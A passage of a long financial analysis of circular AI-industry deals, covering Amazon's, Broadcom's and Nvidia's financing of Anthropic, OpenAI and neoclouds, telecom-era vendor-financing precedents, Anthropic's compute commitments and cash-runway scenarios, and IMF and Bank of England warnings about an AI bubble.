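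Broadcom ties its money more closely to purchases than AMD does, because its customer can't use the support anywhere else. There is still a reasonable case for putting AMD first, since its warrants probably give the customer a stronger reason to order more. OpenAI gets more AMD shares by buying more chips, while Anthropic owes the rent whether or not it uses Broadcom's notes.

Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI ranks above its promise to CoreWeave because OpenAI would have received more money with every gigawatt it installed. The promise encourages CoreWeave to buy Nvidia chips by making the purchases safer, and CoreWeave has to own the chips to benefit. But Nvidia pays it nothing for buying more if it can rent them all out.

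Amazon's deal ranks last because Anthropic must pay its minimum cloud commitment even if it draws no more money from Amazon, and because half of the $10 billion Amazon has already paid went through an ordinary funding round. Nvidia's final $30 billion investment in OpenAI would rank below Amazon's deal if it has no deployment conditions.

A company with close ties to Anthropic doesn't necessarily face a large loss. Broadcom, as a lender to Anthropic, has a claim to repayment and some cash set aside for its benefit. Amazon's nonvoting shares could lose most of their value without Anthropic owing it any compensation, but Amazon bought many of them so cheaply that Anthropic's value could fall a long way before Amazon lost money on those shares.

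### Nvidia's defense and the case against it

Nvidia has defended its investments as a way to support companies that build on its technology. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Huang stressed how important it was for Nvidia chips to run all the leading AI models. This explains why Nvidia might invest in a customer even if it doesn't expect the customer to spend all the money on its chips. Like Amazon and Google, it wants labs to build their software around its chips.

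Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, defended the investments more fully in August 2026, saying that they would bring Nvidia business and good returns and that "our risk is limited". She expected AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. She argued that if one of them changed its plans, other customers could use the same equipment because Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable".

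That argument is convincing if one lab fails, but much weaker if several labs cut their spending together. Nvidia could then lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees while its shares in AI companies fell in value, and used chips would be hard to rent out at a good price. The same weakness applies to Amazon's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics argue that Nvidia's support makes demand look stronger than it is. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, compared the investment and the revenue to the chicken and the egg. The investor Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia's shares, mocked the Ohio plan as "around and around we go". Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia's stock dropped 4.5% in morning trading after news of the talks, and warned that such deals could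 create risks for the wider financial system.

Baker goes further, arguing that Nvidia was "to a large extent" funding purchases of its own chips through shares, loans and guarantees. The available figures support a narrower claim. The investor Tunguz (2026) counted $101 billion in Nvidia's equity stakes in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Nvidia's revenue in its last two reported quarters totaled about $212 billion. Even if Nvidia had invested the whole $101 billion in those six months, and its customers had spent all of it on Nvidia chips, that money would have funded less than half of Nvidia's sales. The real share must be lower, because Nvidia built up these stakes over a longer period.

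Counting only cash, though, leaves out guarantees, which are part of Baker's argument because they can help a customer borrow from someone else. It also leaves out trade credit. Tunguz found that Nvidia's customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion. At that quarter's sales, the extra 15 days were equivalent to lending customers about $16 billion.

Nvidia's support for its customers probably matters more to its growth than to its total sales. Tunguz reported that sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else rose 25%. Hyperscalers can pay for most of their chips with their own cash or borrow cheaply. Neoclouds and AI labs are much more likely to need Nvidia's help, and some of its fastest-growing orders could shrink without it.

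Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) attributed it to revelations about his personal life, not to customer financing. Baker doesn't claim that financing caused the resignation, but predicts that demand for Nvidia's chips will fall sharply if the next chief executive is less willing to support customers. Kress, who defended Nvidia's investments in its customers less than three months earlier, is running the company for now, and Nvidia's new chair said he expected its customer commitments to continue without interruption.

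## What happens if Anthropic cannot use or pay for the capacity

Around 2000, makers of telecom equipment lent billions of dollars to customers that soon went bankrupt, and lost both the loans and the sales. Amazon could likewise lose both its investment and a customer if Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing capacity. But Anthropic has so much cash that this is unlikely before 2029, even if its revenue falls by half.

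### How Lucent and Nortel financed their customers

A 1996 law opened US local telephone markets to new competitors. These start-ups had to build networks before they had many customers, so they needed to borrow heavily. Equipment makers competed for their orders by lending them the money.

Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, committed about $8.1 billion to customer loans and guarantees at its peak, around a quarter of its yearly revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel committed about $3.1 billion, of which customers had borrowed roughly $1.4 billion.

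Suppose a supplier lends a start-up $100 million to buy its switches. The supplier reports $100 million of revenue when it delivers them. If the start-up fails after repaying $10 million, the supplier records a $90 million loss on the loan. It also loses the order it expected for the following year, which usually matters more.

Lucent's best-known failure was WinStar, a start-up that sold wireless telephone and internet connections to businesses. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance any more. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed WinStar to buy equipment long before WinStar needed it, and upheld an order for Lucent to return a loan repayment of about $188 million. The court treated Lucent as an insider although it did not control WinStar. An insider may have to return payments it received up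 to a year before a bankruptcy, compared with 90 days for an ordinary creditor. An investor that is also a supplier could face the longer period if it puts similar pressure on a weak customer.

Lucent recorded charges of about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year and another $1.3 billion in 2002. Over the same two years, its annual revenue fell from $28.9 billion to $12.3 billion, excluding businesses it had spun off. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002. The bad loans account for only a small part of this damage. Established telephone companies also cut their orders, and most had never needed a supplier's loan.

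### How well the comparison fits

Lucent's customers owed interest and principal on fixed dates, so one bad year could put them in default. Amazon holds shares and interest-free notes, and Anthropic can go for years without paying anything on either. That removes one common cause of the telecom bankruptcies. But Anthropic's $110 billion cloud minimum resembles a debt, because Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less. The closest match to Lucent is Broadcom, whose notes let Anthropic postpone chip rent at 9% interest, as Rijo found in the S-1's exhibits.

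Amazon is also much stronger financially than Lucent, which lost its investment-grade credit rating in 2001. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. It has paid or promised Anthropic and OpenAI a total of $83 billion, about half that amount. But Amazon is spending more than its operations bring in, which weakens this comparison.

When the telecom boom ended, only a small fraction of the fiber in the ground was carrying traffic. Anthropic, by contrast, says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic can use the capacity it has now, but most of what it has ordered hasn't been built yet. Telecom executives also believed they were short of capacity. Many people repeated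 the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. The companies that had built for the faster rate failed even though demand kept growing.

The biggest difference between WinStar and Anthropic is revenue. WinStar never made a profit and depended on lenders to stay in business. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2024, but its revenue now far exceeds its computing costs.

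Fiber lasts for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply and filled it with traffic. Amazon's position is worse in this respect because an AI chip may be worth little after five or six years, too soon for a supplier to wait ten years for demand to catch up.

### What Anthropic owes and when

Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November put its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sean reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, about 1.03 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Both dollar figures rose slightly in the amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the new figures and a rough schedule from that amendment.

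| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The yearly bill rises because much of the capacity is still to come. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Some contracts will outlast the equipment. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic leases Broadcom's chips for five years, while some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap.

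Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay for computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, customers were under contract to pay about $10.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow this gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

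At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended ordering capacity so far ahead. He argued that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and could be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected growth to be slower than that only about one time in ten. Anthropic has signed most of its present commitments since then, so his remark doesn't show how much margin for error it has now. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need even more computing capacity than it has ordered.

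Anthropic has a lot of cash to meet these bills. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then received about $91.6 billion from its IPO and $26.0 billion from the share sale to its suppliers, before fees. That makes $249.5 billion, or $264.3 billion with its unused credit line, about 3.7 times what falls due in the first 12 months.

### If revenue doubles, stays flat or halves

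How long the cash lasts depends mostly on revenue. The cases below cover the two years from October 2026 to September 2028 and rest on these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $250 billion, as if the IPO money had already arrived. IPO fees are ignored.
- Revenue starts at $68 billion a year, the third-quarter rate. It rises or falls in a straight line until September 2028 and then stays at that level. Customers pay immediately.
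- Anthropic pays $71 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first year and 25% more each year after that. At that growth rate, the total reaches $451 billion by the end of 2030, matching the schedule in the filing.
- Anthropic buys nothing beyond its existing commitments and cancels none of them.
- Other cash costs are $18 billion a year. If revenue grows, they grow in proportion, but if revenue falls, Anthropic doesn't cut them.
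- Anthropic pays no tax, earns no interest and raises no new money. It doesn't use its credit line, Amazon's remaining $15 billion, Google's conditional funding or Broadcom's notes.

The $18 billion comes from the third-quarter results. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. On revenue of $17.0 billion, that implies costs of about $14.4 billion, of which $9.9 billion was computing. The remaining $4.5 billion a quarter is $18 billion a year.

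| Revenue by September 2028 | Two-year revenue | Computing payments | Other cash costs | Cash left in September 2028 | When the cash runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles to $136 billion a year | $204 billion | $159 billion | $54 billion | $241 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $136 billion | $159 billion | $36 billion | $191 billion | Around the start of 2031 |
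| Halves to $34 billion a year | $102 billion | $159 billion | $36 billion | $157 billion | Spring 2030 |

Anthropic gets through the two years in all three cases. The danger comes afterward, when its yearly computing bill passes $100 billion. If revenue stops growing, even without any customers leaving, Anthropic loses $21 billion of cash in the first year and $88 billion in the fourth.

The doubling case also uses a little cash, because committed spending rises about as fast as revenue. To break even on these assumptions in the year to September 2030, Anthropic would need about $188 billion of revenue, 2.8 times its present rate, which means growing by about a third every year. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its plans don't depend on growing nearly as fast as it has recently.

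A sudden collapse in revenue would be worse than a gradual one. If revenue halved immediately and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of cash at the end of 2029. The IPO made these dates much later. Without it, Anthropic would run out of cash in early 2029 if revenue halved gradually, and in late 2029 if revenue stayed flat.

The cases leave out two things that could change the dates by months. The first is $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031, which are not counted in Anthropic's commitments. If Anthropic paid for them evenly over those four years, it would run out of cash in spring 2030 with flat revenue and in autumn 2029 with halved revenue. The second is that Anthropic can cancel its contracts with SpaceXAI. Kahn's count of Anthropic's cloud commitments includes those contracts at their full $120.5 billion. If the $900.9 billion figure does too, cancelling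 them by mid-2027 would save almost $100 billion, enough to keep Anthropic going until about the end of 2030 with halved revenue.

Anthropic would also be in trouble well before it ran out of cash. US accounting rules require a company to warn investors if there is substantial doubt that it can meet its obligations over the following year. In the halving case, that warning would be due around spring 2029 unless Anthropic had a convincing plan to raise money or cut its bills. Customers might then hesitate to build their software on Claude, and suppliers might ask for payment in advance.

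Anthropic would probably still use the capacity if customers left. For the first half of 2026, Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, and Global Data Center Hub puts total computing and infrastructure expense at $8.9 billion. Most of the computing therefore went to developing models and other work. Anthropic could use the spare chips for training, in the hope of winning customers back with a better model. High usage would be a poor sign of financial health in that case, because Anthropic would be paying for the chips out of its savings.

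### How a shortfall would reach Amazon

Amazon would record a loss on its stake in Anthropic long before Anthropic missed a payment, because Anthropic's shares now have a market price. The stake was worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, so if that price halved, Amazon's pre-tax income would fall by about $80 billion.

Amazon's backlog would shrink next. Anthropic accounts for about 18% of it. Amazon would have to remove some of that amount if the companies agreed to a smaller minimum, or if Amazon could no longer count on payment.

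A new agreement of this kind is more likely than a sudden default. Amazon might let Anthropic pay later, spread the minimum over more years or accept shares instead of cash. Any of these would help Anthropic survive and protect the value of Amazon's stake. It would also be a new round of vendor financing. This would be much closer to what Lucent did than the April deal was, because this time Anthropic would need the help to pay for capacity it had already ordered.

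If Anthropic did go bankrupt, it could ask the court to let it abandon the AWS contract. If this happened in spring 2030, after four years of average payments, Anthropic would have paid $44 billion of the $110 billion minimum. Amazon would claim damages for the other $66 billion, minus what it could earn by renting the capacity to somebody else. Amazon would have to share whatever Anthropic had left with other creditors, since on the schedule above Anthropic would still have roughly $560 billion of commitments to all its suppliers.

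Amazon would still have to record the cost of the data centers. Suppose it spends $30 billion on chips for Anthropic and spreads the cost over five years, recording $6 billion of depreciation a year. Anthropic pays $11 billion a year, and electricity and other running costs come to $2 billion, leaving AWS a $3 billion profit. If Anthropic stops paying and nobody else rents the chips, AWS can switch them off and save the $2 billion, but it still records the $6 billion of depreciation, so its $3 billion yearly profit becomes a $6 billion loss. That $9 billion change is about an eighth of AWS's operating income at its current rate, which would hurt Amazon but wouldn't threaten it.

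If other customers rented the same chips for 60% of what Anthropic paid, AWS would collect $6.6 billion and lose only $1.4 billion a year. The price Amazon could get from the next customer therefore matters more than the amount it could recover in bankruptcy.

### Amazon's spending and its combined exposure

Amazon is already spending faster than cash comes in. It plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In February it had planned to spend $200 billion, and chief executive Andy Jassy blamed the $20 billion increase mainly on higher memory chip prices. Most of that increase therefore pays for the same capacity at a higher price. Most of the $220 billion is for AI, but it also covers robots and satellites.

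Amazon's free cash flow fell to negative $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, from $14.8 billion the year before. Its operating cash flow grew 29%, but net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Amazon had also signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Sean.

Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, so losing all of it would increase Amazon's current cash outflow by about a quarter, less whatever Amazon saved on running costs. Amazon could cover the shortfall by borrowing or building less, but borrowing would be harder if lenders had become worried about AI in general.

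Adding up Amazon's possible losses would overstate the total, because some of them count the same money twice. The table assumes that Anthropic fails in spring 2030 and that Amazon's stake is still valued at the IPO price just before then.

| What Amazon could lose | Amount | What the figure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of its Anthropic shares | $161 billion | A loss on paper, which Amazon would report as the share price fell |
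| Cash it has invested | $18 billion | Already spent, and paid for the shares above as well as the notes |
| The rest of the cloud minimum | $66 billion | Revenue over the following six years, before any savings or replacement customers |
| Backlog | $66 billion | The same unpaid minimum, as it appears in Amazon's accounts |
| Spending on chips and data centers | Undisclosed | A loss only to the extent that nobody else rents the capacity at a good enough price |

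The rows add up to more than $300 billion, which greatly overstates the loss. Amazon's cash loss would be its investment and whatever it couldn't recover on the equipment. Its shareholders could lose much more, because today's share price presumably includes the value of the Anthropic stake and some of the growth investors expect from AWS.

Amazon's losses would come at the same time because they have the same cause. If businesses spent less on Claude, Anthropic's share price would fall, it would need less new computing capacity, and AWS would collect less from selling Claude through Bedrock. If demand also fell for OpenAI and the rest of the industry, other cloud companies would have empty data centers too, which would lower the rent Amazon could charge for its own.

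### What limits the losses

Amazon's best protection is that other customers could use the capacity. AWS's annualized sales are about $52 billion higher than a year ago, and at that pace they grow by the equivalent of Anthropic's average annual minimum every two and a half months. In the third quarter, AWS signed new agreements with companies including Meta, Salesforce, Oracle and OpenAI.

Amazon would need longer to find customers for Trainium than for Nvidia chips, because the customers would first have to adapt their software. OpenAI has already agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon could also run other companies' models on the chips and sell access through Bedrock, which now offers models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. If Anthropic's customers switched from Claude to one of those models but stayed on AWS, Amazon might be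 able to serve them with some of the same machines.

Amazon has also built only part of the 5 gigawatts it promised. Nearly one gigawatt was due by the end of 2026. If Anthropic's growth stalled in 2027, the companies could agree to delay later stages, and Amazon could send the chips elsewhere or not make them. It would still own some land and buildings it didn't need, but these keep their value much longer than chips.

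The $15 billion that Amazon hasn't yet paid protects it less than it appears to. If construction stopped, no more of the money would become available, but Anthropic could probably still draw whatever Amazon's earlier deliveries had released, even if Anthropic's sales were poor. In the halving case, Anthropic would have to warn investors about its finances around the time the facility expires in 2029, so it would have good reason to draw the money just before then. Amazon would be putting another $15 billion into a failing customer, and at the rate Anthropic would be losing cash by 2030, the money would last about six weeks.

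The shortage of computing capacity protects Amazon for now. Jassy said in the summer that even $220 billion of spending would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet demand in 2026. If Anthropic gave up its chips tomorrow, Amazon could probably rent out most of them quickly. But shortages can end abruptly, partly because they encourage buyers to order more than they need. Cisco, a telecom equipment maker, had trouble getting enough parts in 2000, so it ordered far ahead. In the spring of 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory that it no longer expected to sell.

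## Whether circular deals are evidence of an AI bubble

Circular deals are weak evidence that AI shares are overpriced, because suppliers finance their customers in healthy booms as well as in bubbles. The deals matter more for what would happen if AI spending fell. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England both warned in autumn 2026 that such deals could spread losses, but also found that markets had held up so far.

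### What would count as a bubble

A share is in a bubble if it costs more than the cash its owners can reasonably expect from it, after allowing for delay and risk. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) treats the price as the sum of this fundamental value and a bubble component, which lasts only while buyers expect to resell at a higher price.

A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $50 if investors require a 10% return, so it looks overpriced at $80. But if the payments grow by 4% a year, the share is worth about $83, and $80 is a fair price. Anyone who calls a share overpriced is therefore also forecasting its payments. Wang and Chen concede this objection, which they take from the economist Eugene Fama, and want several kinds of evidence before they call anything a bubble.

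Some people who call AI a bubble mean that shares are overpriced, but many have other worries, such as companies building more data centers than customers will pay for, or AI companies borrowing so much that their losses would spread to lenders. Each problem can occur without the others. Data centers could be full while their owners' shares are overpriced, and a company that overbuilds with its own cash mainly hurts its own shareholders.

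Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud platforms to AI labs and applications, and propose five checks for each:

- how much of a company's business really depends on AI
- how its price compares with its fundamental value under several scenarios
- whether its price growth feeds on itself
- whether hype and sales of new shares are growing faster than earnings
- whether its capital expenditure can pay for itself

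The third check tests whether prices rise faster as they get higher. It can show when a run-up began, but it can't distinguish a bubble from a business that is growing just as quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, so even a very steep rise in its valuation would be weak evidence of a bubble.

Wang and Chen reviewed other research and planned tests but didn't run them. As of May 2026, they judged AI to be "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They thought the leading chip and cloud companies had solid support from revenue, and saw more risk in highly valued private labs, applications with thin profits and speculative data center projects. They left circular financing as an open problem and proposed studying it by mapping suppliers' investments against purchase commitments.

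Anthropic's S-1 has since provided much of the information they wanted about labs, including computing costs and customer retention. On their scale, Anthropic's third-quarter results fit a "boom", meaning fast and uncertain growth while fundamentals also improve. The next level is "bubble risk", when valuations rise faster than fundamentals. Anthropic has moved toward bubble risk since its IPO, because its price has risen from about 22 to 32 times annualized revenue with no new results to justify the increase.

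### Whether the deals have inflated share prices

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the most sweeping case against circular deals. In Grogan's account, a cloud company buys shares in a lab at a price it declares, later investors start from that price, and the lab spends the money on the cloud company's computing. An ordinary investor would press the lab to use less computing, but the cloud company profits when the lab uses more. Grogan argued in March 2026 that this structure was already collapsing.

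The conflict of interest is real, but the evidence from Anthropic doesn't fit the rest of the argument very well. Investment firms that sell no computing led Anthropic's May funding round. Its computing costs fell from about twice its revenue to 55% of revenue within a year, which would be surprising if its suppliers were encouraging waste. Its valuation also more than doubled within three months of Grogan's paper. A rising valuation can't rule out a bubble, but Anthropic's sales were rising quickly too.

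Hera Hyeonseo Lee made a more careful argument in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, after Amazon's first-quarter results. Lee accepts that outside investors set Anthropic's price, but points out that they know Amazon and Google will supply the company. Berkshire Hathaway's profits swing with the value of its Apple shares, much as Amazon's swing with the value of its Anthropic stake, but Berkshire doesn't sell Apple cloud services. Lee worries that Amazon's gains on the stake mislead people who judge shares by headline earnings, and that index funds then put more retirement savings into Amazon as its market value grows.

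Amazon earned $2.78 a share that quarter, while analysts had expected $1.64. The Anthropic gain was worth roughly $1.17 a share after tax, so without it Amazon would have earned about $1.61, slightly less than analysts expected.

It's much less clear that anyone paid more for Amazon's shares as a result. The shares rose more than 4% after the report, but Amazon had also announced that AWS's growth had reached 28%. Analysts expected third-quarter earnings of $1.97 a share, far too little to include another gain like the second quarter's. Professional investors seem to exclude these gains, though small investors may not.

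Real profits elsewhere in the industry are the main argument against a general bubble in share prices. According to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), the IMF found that companies at the core of the industry had stayed profitable, which eased the pressure on valuations. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia, which had $75.2 billion of data center revenue in a single quarter. But part of that revenue comes from labs and neoclouds that Nvidia helps finance, so its profits are only partial evidence that demand will last.

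### Whether companies are building too much

Wang and Chen test for overbuilding with a payback condition. AI equipment pays its way in a given year if:

AI revenue ≥ (capital expenditure ÷ useful life) + operating costs + (cost of capital × capital invested)

The first term on the right spreads the purchase price over the years the equipment lasts. The last term is the return investors could have earned by putting the same money elsewhere.

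A hypothetical cloud company spends $30 billion on chips for a lab, pays $2 billion a year to run them and receives $11 billion a year from the lab. The chips last five years, and investors require a 10% return. In the first year, the company needs $6 billion for depreciation, $2 billion for running costs and $3 billion for its investors, a total of $11 billion, so it breaks even. The amount it needs falls in later years because less money remains tied up in the chips, and it averages $9.8 billion a year over the five years.

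| Useful life of the chips | Depreciation per year | Revenue needed in the first year | Average revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $10.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 4 years | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 5 years | $6.0 billion | $11.0 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 6 years | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

At $11 billion a year, the investment pays off if the chips last five years but loses money if they last four. Losing a year raises the average requirement more when the chips' life is already short. Going from six years to five adds about $1 billion, while going from four to three adds $2.6 billion. The cost of capital matters much less. Cutting it from 10% to 8% in the five-year case saves less than $0.4 billion a year.

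A chip's useful life is how long customers will pay enough to use it, which may be shorter than the time it keeps working. If newer chips can do the same work for half the cost, the owners of older chips have to compete at that price. If a company assumes a longer life in its accounts, it reports a higher profit now and a bigger loss later.

The payback condition also counts revenue that the cloud company funded itself. Suppose the cloud company gave the lab $2 billion of each year's $11 billion by buying shares that turned out to be worthless. Only $9 billion a year would come from outside, which isn't enough even if the chips last five years. Circular financing could hide overbuilding in this way. Normally a customer that can't pay stops ordering and the supplier builds less, but a supplier that covers the customer's shortfall keeps building for demand that may never exist without its help.

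For the industry as a whole, Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that put AI capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026. Recovering that year's spending over five years at a 10% cost of capital would require about $230 billion of revenue in the first year, before electricity and other running costs. Recovering it over three years would require about $332 billion. These figures are too high to the extent that the money went on buildings, which last much longer than chips. But they leave out everything the companies bought in 2025 and will buy in 2027.

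End customers have to supply that money eventually, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter. The total also includes capacity for OpenAI, thousands of other AI companies and the cloud companies' own products, so no single lab has to pay for it all. Still, AI revenue has to keep growing very quickly for several years to justify what companies have already spent.

The shortage of computing capacity is good evidence that companies haven't overbuilt yet. Wang and Chen note that the shortage could also explain chip makers' high profit margins, but they warn that some orders may be duplicates and that margins could fall once supply catches up. They also cite studies in which AI made people more productive at writing and customer support. Those gains give businesses a reason to keep paying for AI, though competition between labs could pass most of the benefit to customers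 and leave too little revenue to pay for the chips.

Estimates of how much demand depends on suppliers' money are rough. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026) cites an estimate by UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that a pullback in Nvidia's financing could remove $50 billion or more from the system. If $50 billion came out of one year's orders for Nvidia's chips, the loss would be about 11% of annual sales at the latest quarterly rate. The loss would be larger if other suppliers pulled back at the same time, and customers would find it harder to pay for much of the equipment Nvidia had already sold.

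### Whether borrowing would spread the losses

The best estimate of how much debt accompanies circular deals comes from an IMF review of 14 deals since 2023 (summarized in Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

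The equity equals 21% of the commitments, close to the 23% in Amazon's April deal with Anthropic. Including the debt raises the financing to 68% of the commitments. Amazon's deal therefore has a typical share of equity but unusually little ordinary debt.

Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the companies that received the investments owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and revenue promises. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", because a supplier's investment in a customer loses value at the same time as the customer's orders. Vamvakidis and Wu add that the debt behind the deals would then lose value too, which Wu described to reporters as a "triple whammy".

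Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* reports that the IMF distinguishes core AI companies from the rest. Tom's Hardware guesses that the core includes chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. Circular deals blur this distinction because core companies own shares in some of the weaker ones and guarantee their payments, so losses from a weaker company's failure could spread to the core.

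The largest suppliers can absorb big losses because they earn so much from their other businesses, but they are borrowing much more than they used to. The IMF found that hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that their free cash flow is falling fast, Stan reports. The Bank of England estimates their share at about 8% for 2026, or more than $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

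The Bank of England also estimated that hyperscalers have just over $4 trillion of debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The figure doesn't measure losses. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists Amazon among the six companies in the estimate. The total presumably includes Amazon's $165 billion of leases that haven't started, but it shouldn't include Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment, because Anthropic owes that money to Amazon.

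The Bank of England's tone has become more worried over the past year. In December 2025, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, it expected about half of a possible $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending to come from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt. It warned about what could happen if prices fell. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and found that other weaknesses had already amplified some market falls. But it also found that the effects on other markets were limited and that the UK financial system was resilient.

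Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named three things that could turn AI investment into a wider problem: overvalued returns, late profits and weaker public trust (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Late profits are particularly dangerous for companies with debt, because a data center that would eventually pay for itself can still bankrupt its owner if the loans fall due first.

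In November, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva put circular financing at just over $1 trillion and called it relatively small but growing quickly. In the IMF's worst case from October, disappointment over AI cuts US share prices by 20% in 2026 and leaves world output 1.1% below its expected level by 2028. That loss is about a third of the growth the IMF forecasts for 2026, which would be painful but well short of a collapse. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF's view is that such a shock need not threaten the financial system unless other weaknesses amplify it.

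Banks may be one weakness. In the IMF's latest stress test, which models a general downturn, banks holding 22% of global banking assets fell below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF wants regulators to limit banks' exposure to AI and make them hold more capital against it.

### What regulators and legislators have done

Officials have mostly responded to circular deals with warnings and inquiries. Lee describes a joint inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice into how competitors work together, which covers investments paid in cloud credits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have argued that partnerships between cloud companies and labs are effectively mergers. These efforts concern competition and wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk of a bubble.

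In October, Warren also wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company's IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, Stan reports. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, which could make hearings or legislation more likely.

Lee proposes that the SEC make cloud companies separately disclose gains on stakes in their own customers, that the US accounting standards board reconsider whether such gains belong in net income, and that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, study the risk to the financial system. None of the three bodies appears to have adopted these proposals. The standards board's 2025 update covers shares that a company receives as payment, not later gains on those shares.

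The disclosure rule would change Amazon's reports very little, since Amazon already keeps the gains out of operating income and identifies Anthropic as their main source. Investors would learn more if cloud companies had to disclose how much revenue they receive from the companies they fund. Amazon doesn't disclose this figure for Anthropic.

### The market falls of October and November 2026

AI shares fell in late October after Alphabet reported slower growth than analysts had expected. D'Innocenzio reported that Alphabet had spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter and used up more cash. Its stock plunged the next day. Investors were already worried about whether the industry's spending would pay off.

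Amazon's shares dropped more than 5% in after-hours trading on 29 October, but AI was probably not the main reason. AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years, while Amazon's total sales and earnings were slightly below forecasts and the company was cautious about the holiday shopping season.

The falls in November were larger. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, US indexes reached seven-month lows on worries about AI, and Asian markets fell by up to 4% early the next morning. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value that week. Prices then partly recovered, with Nvidia leading the swings.

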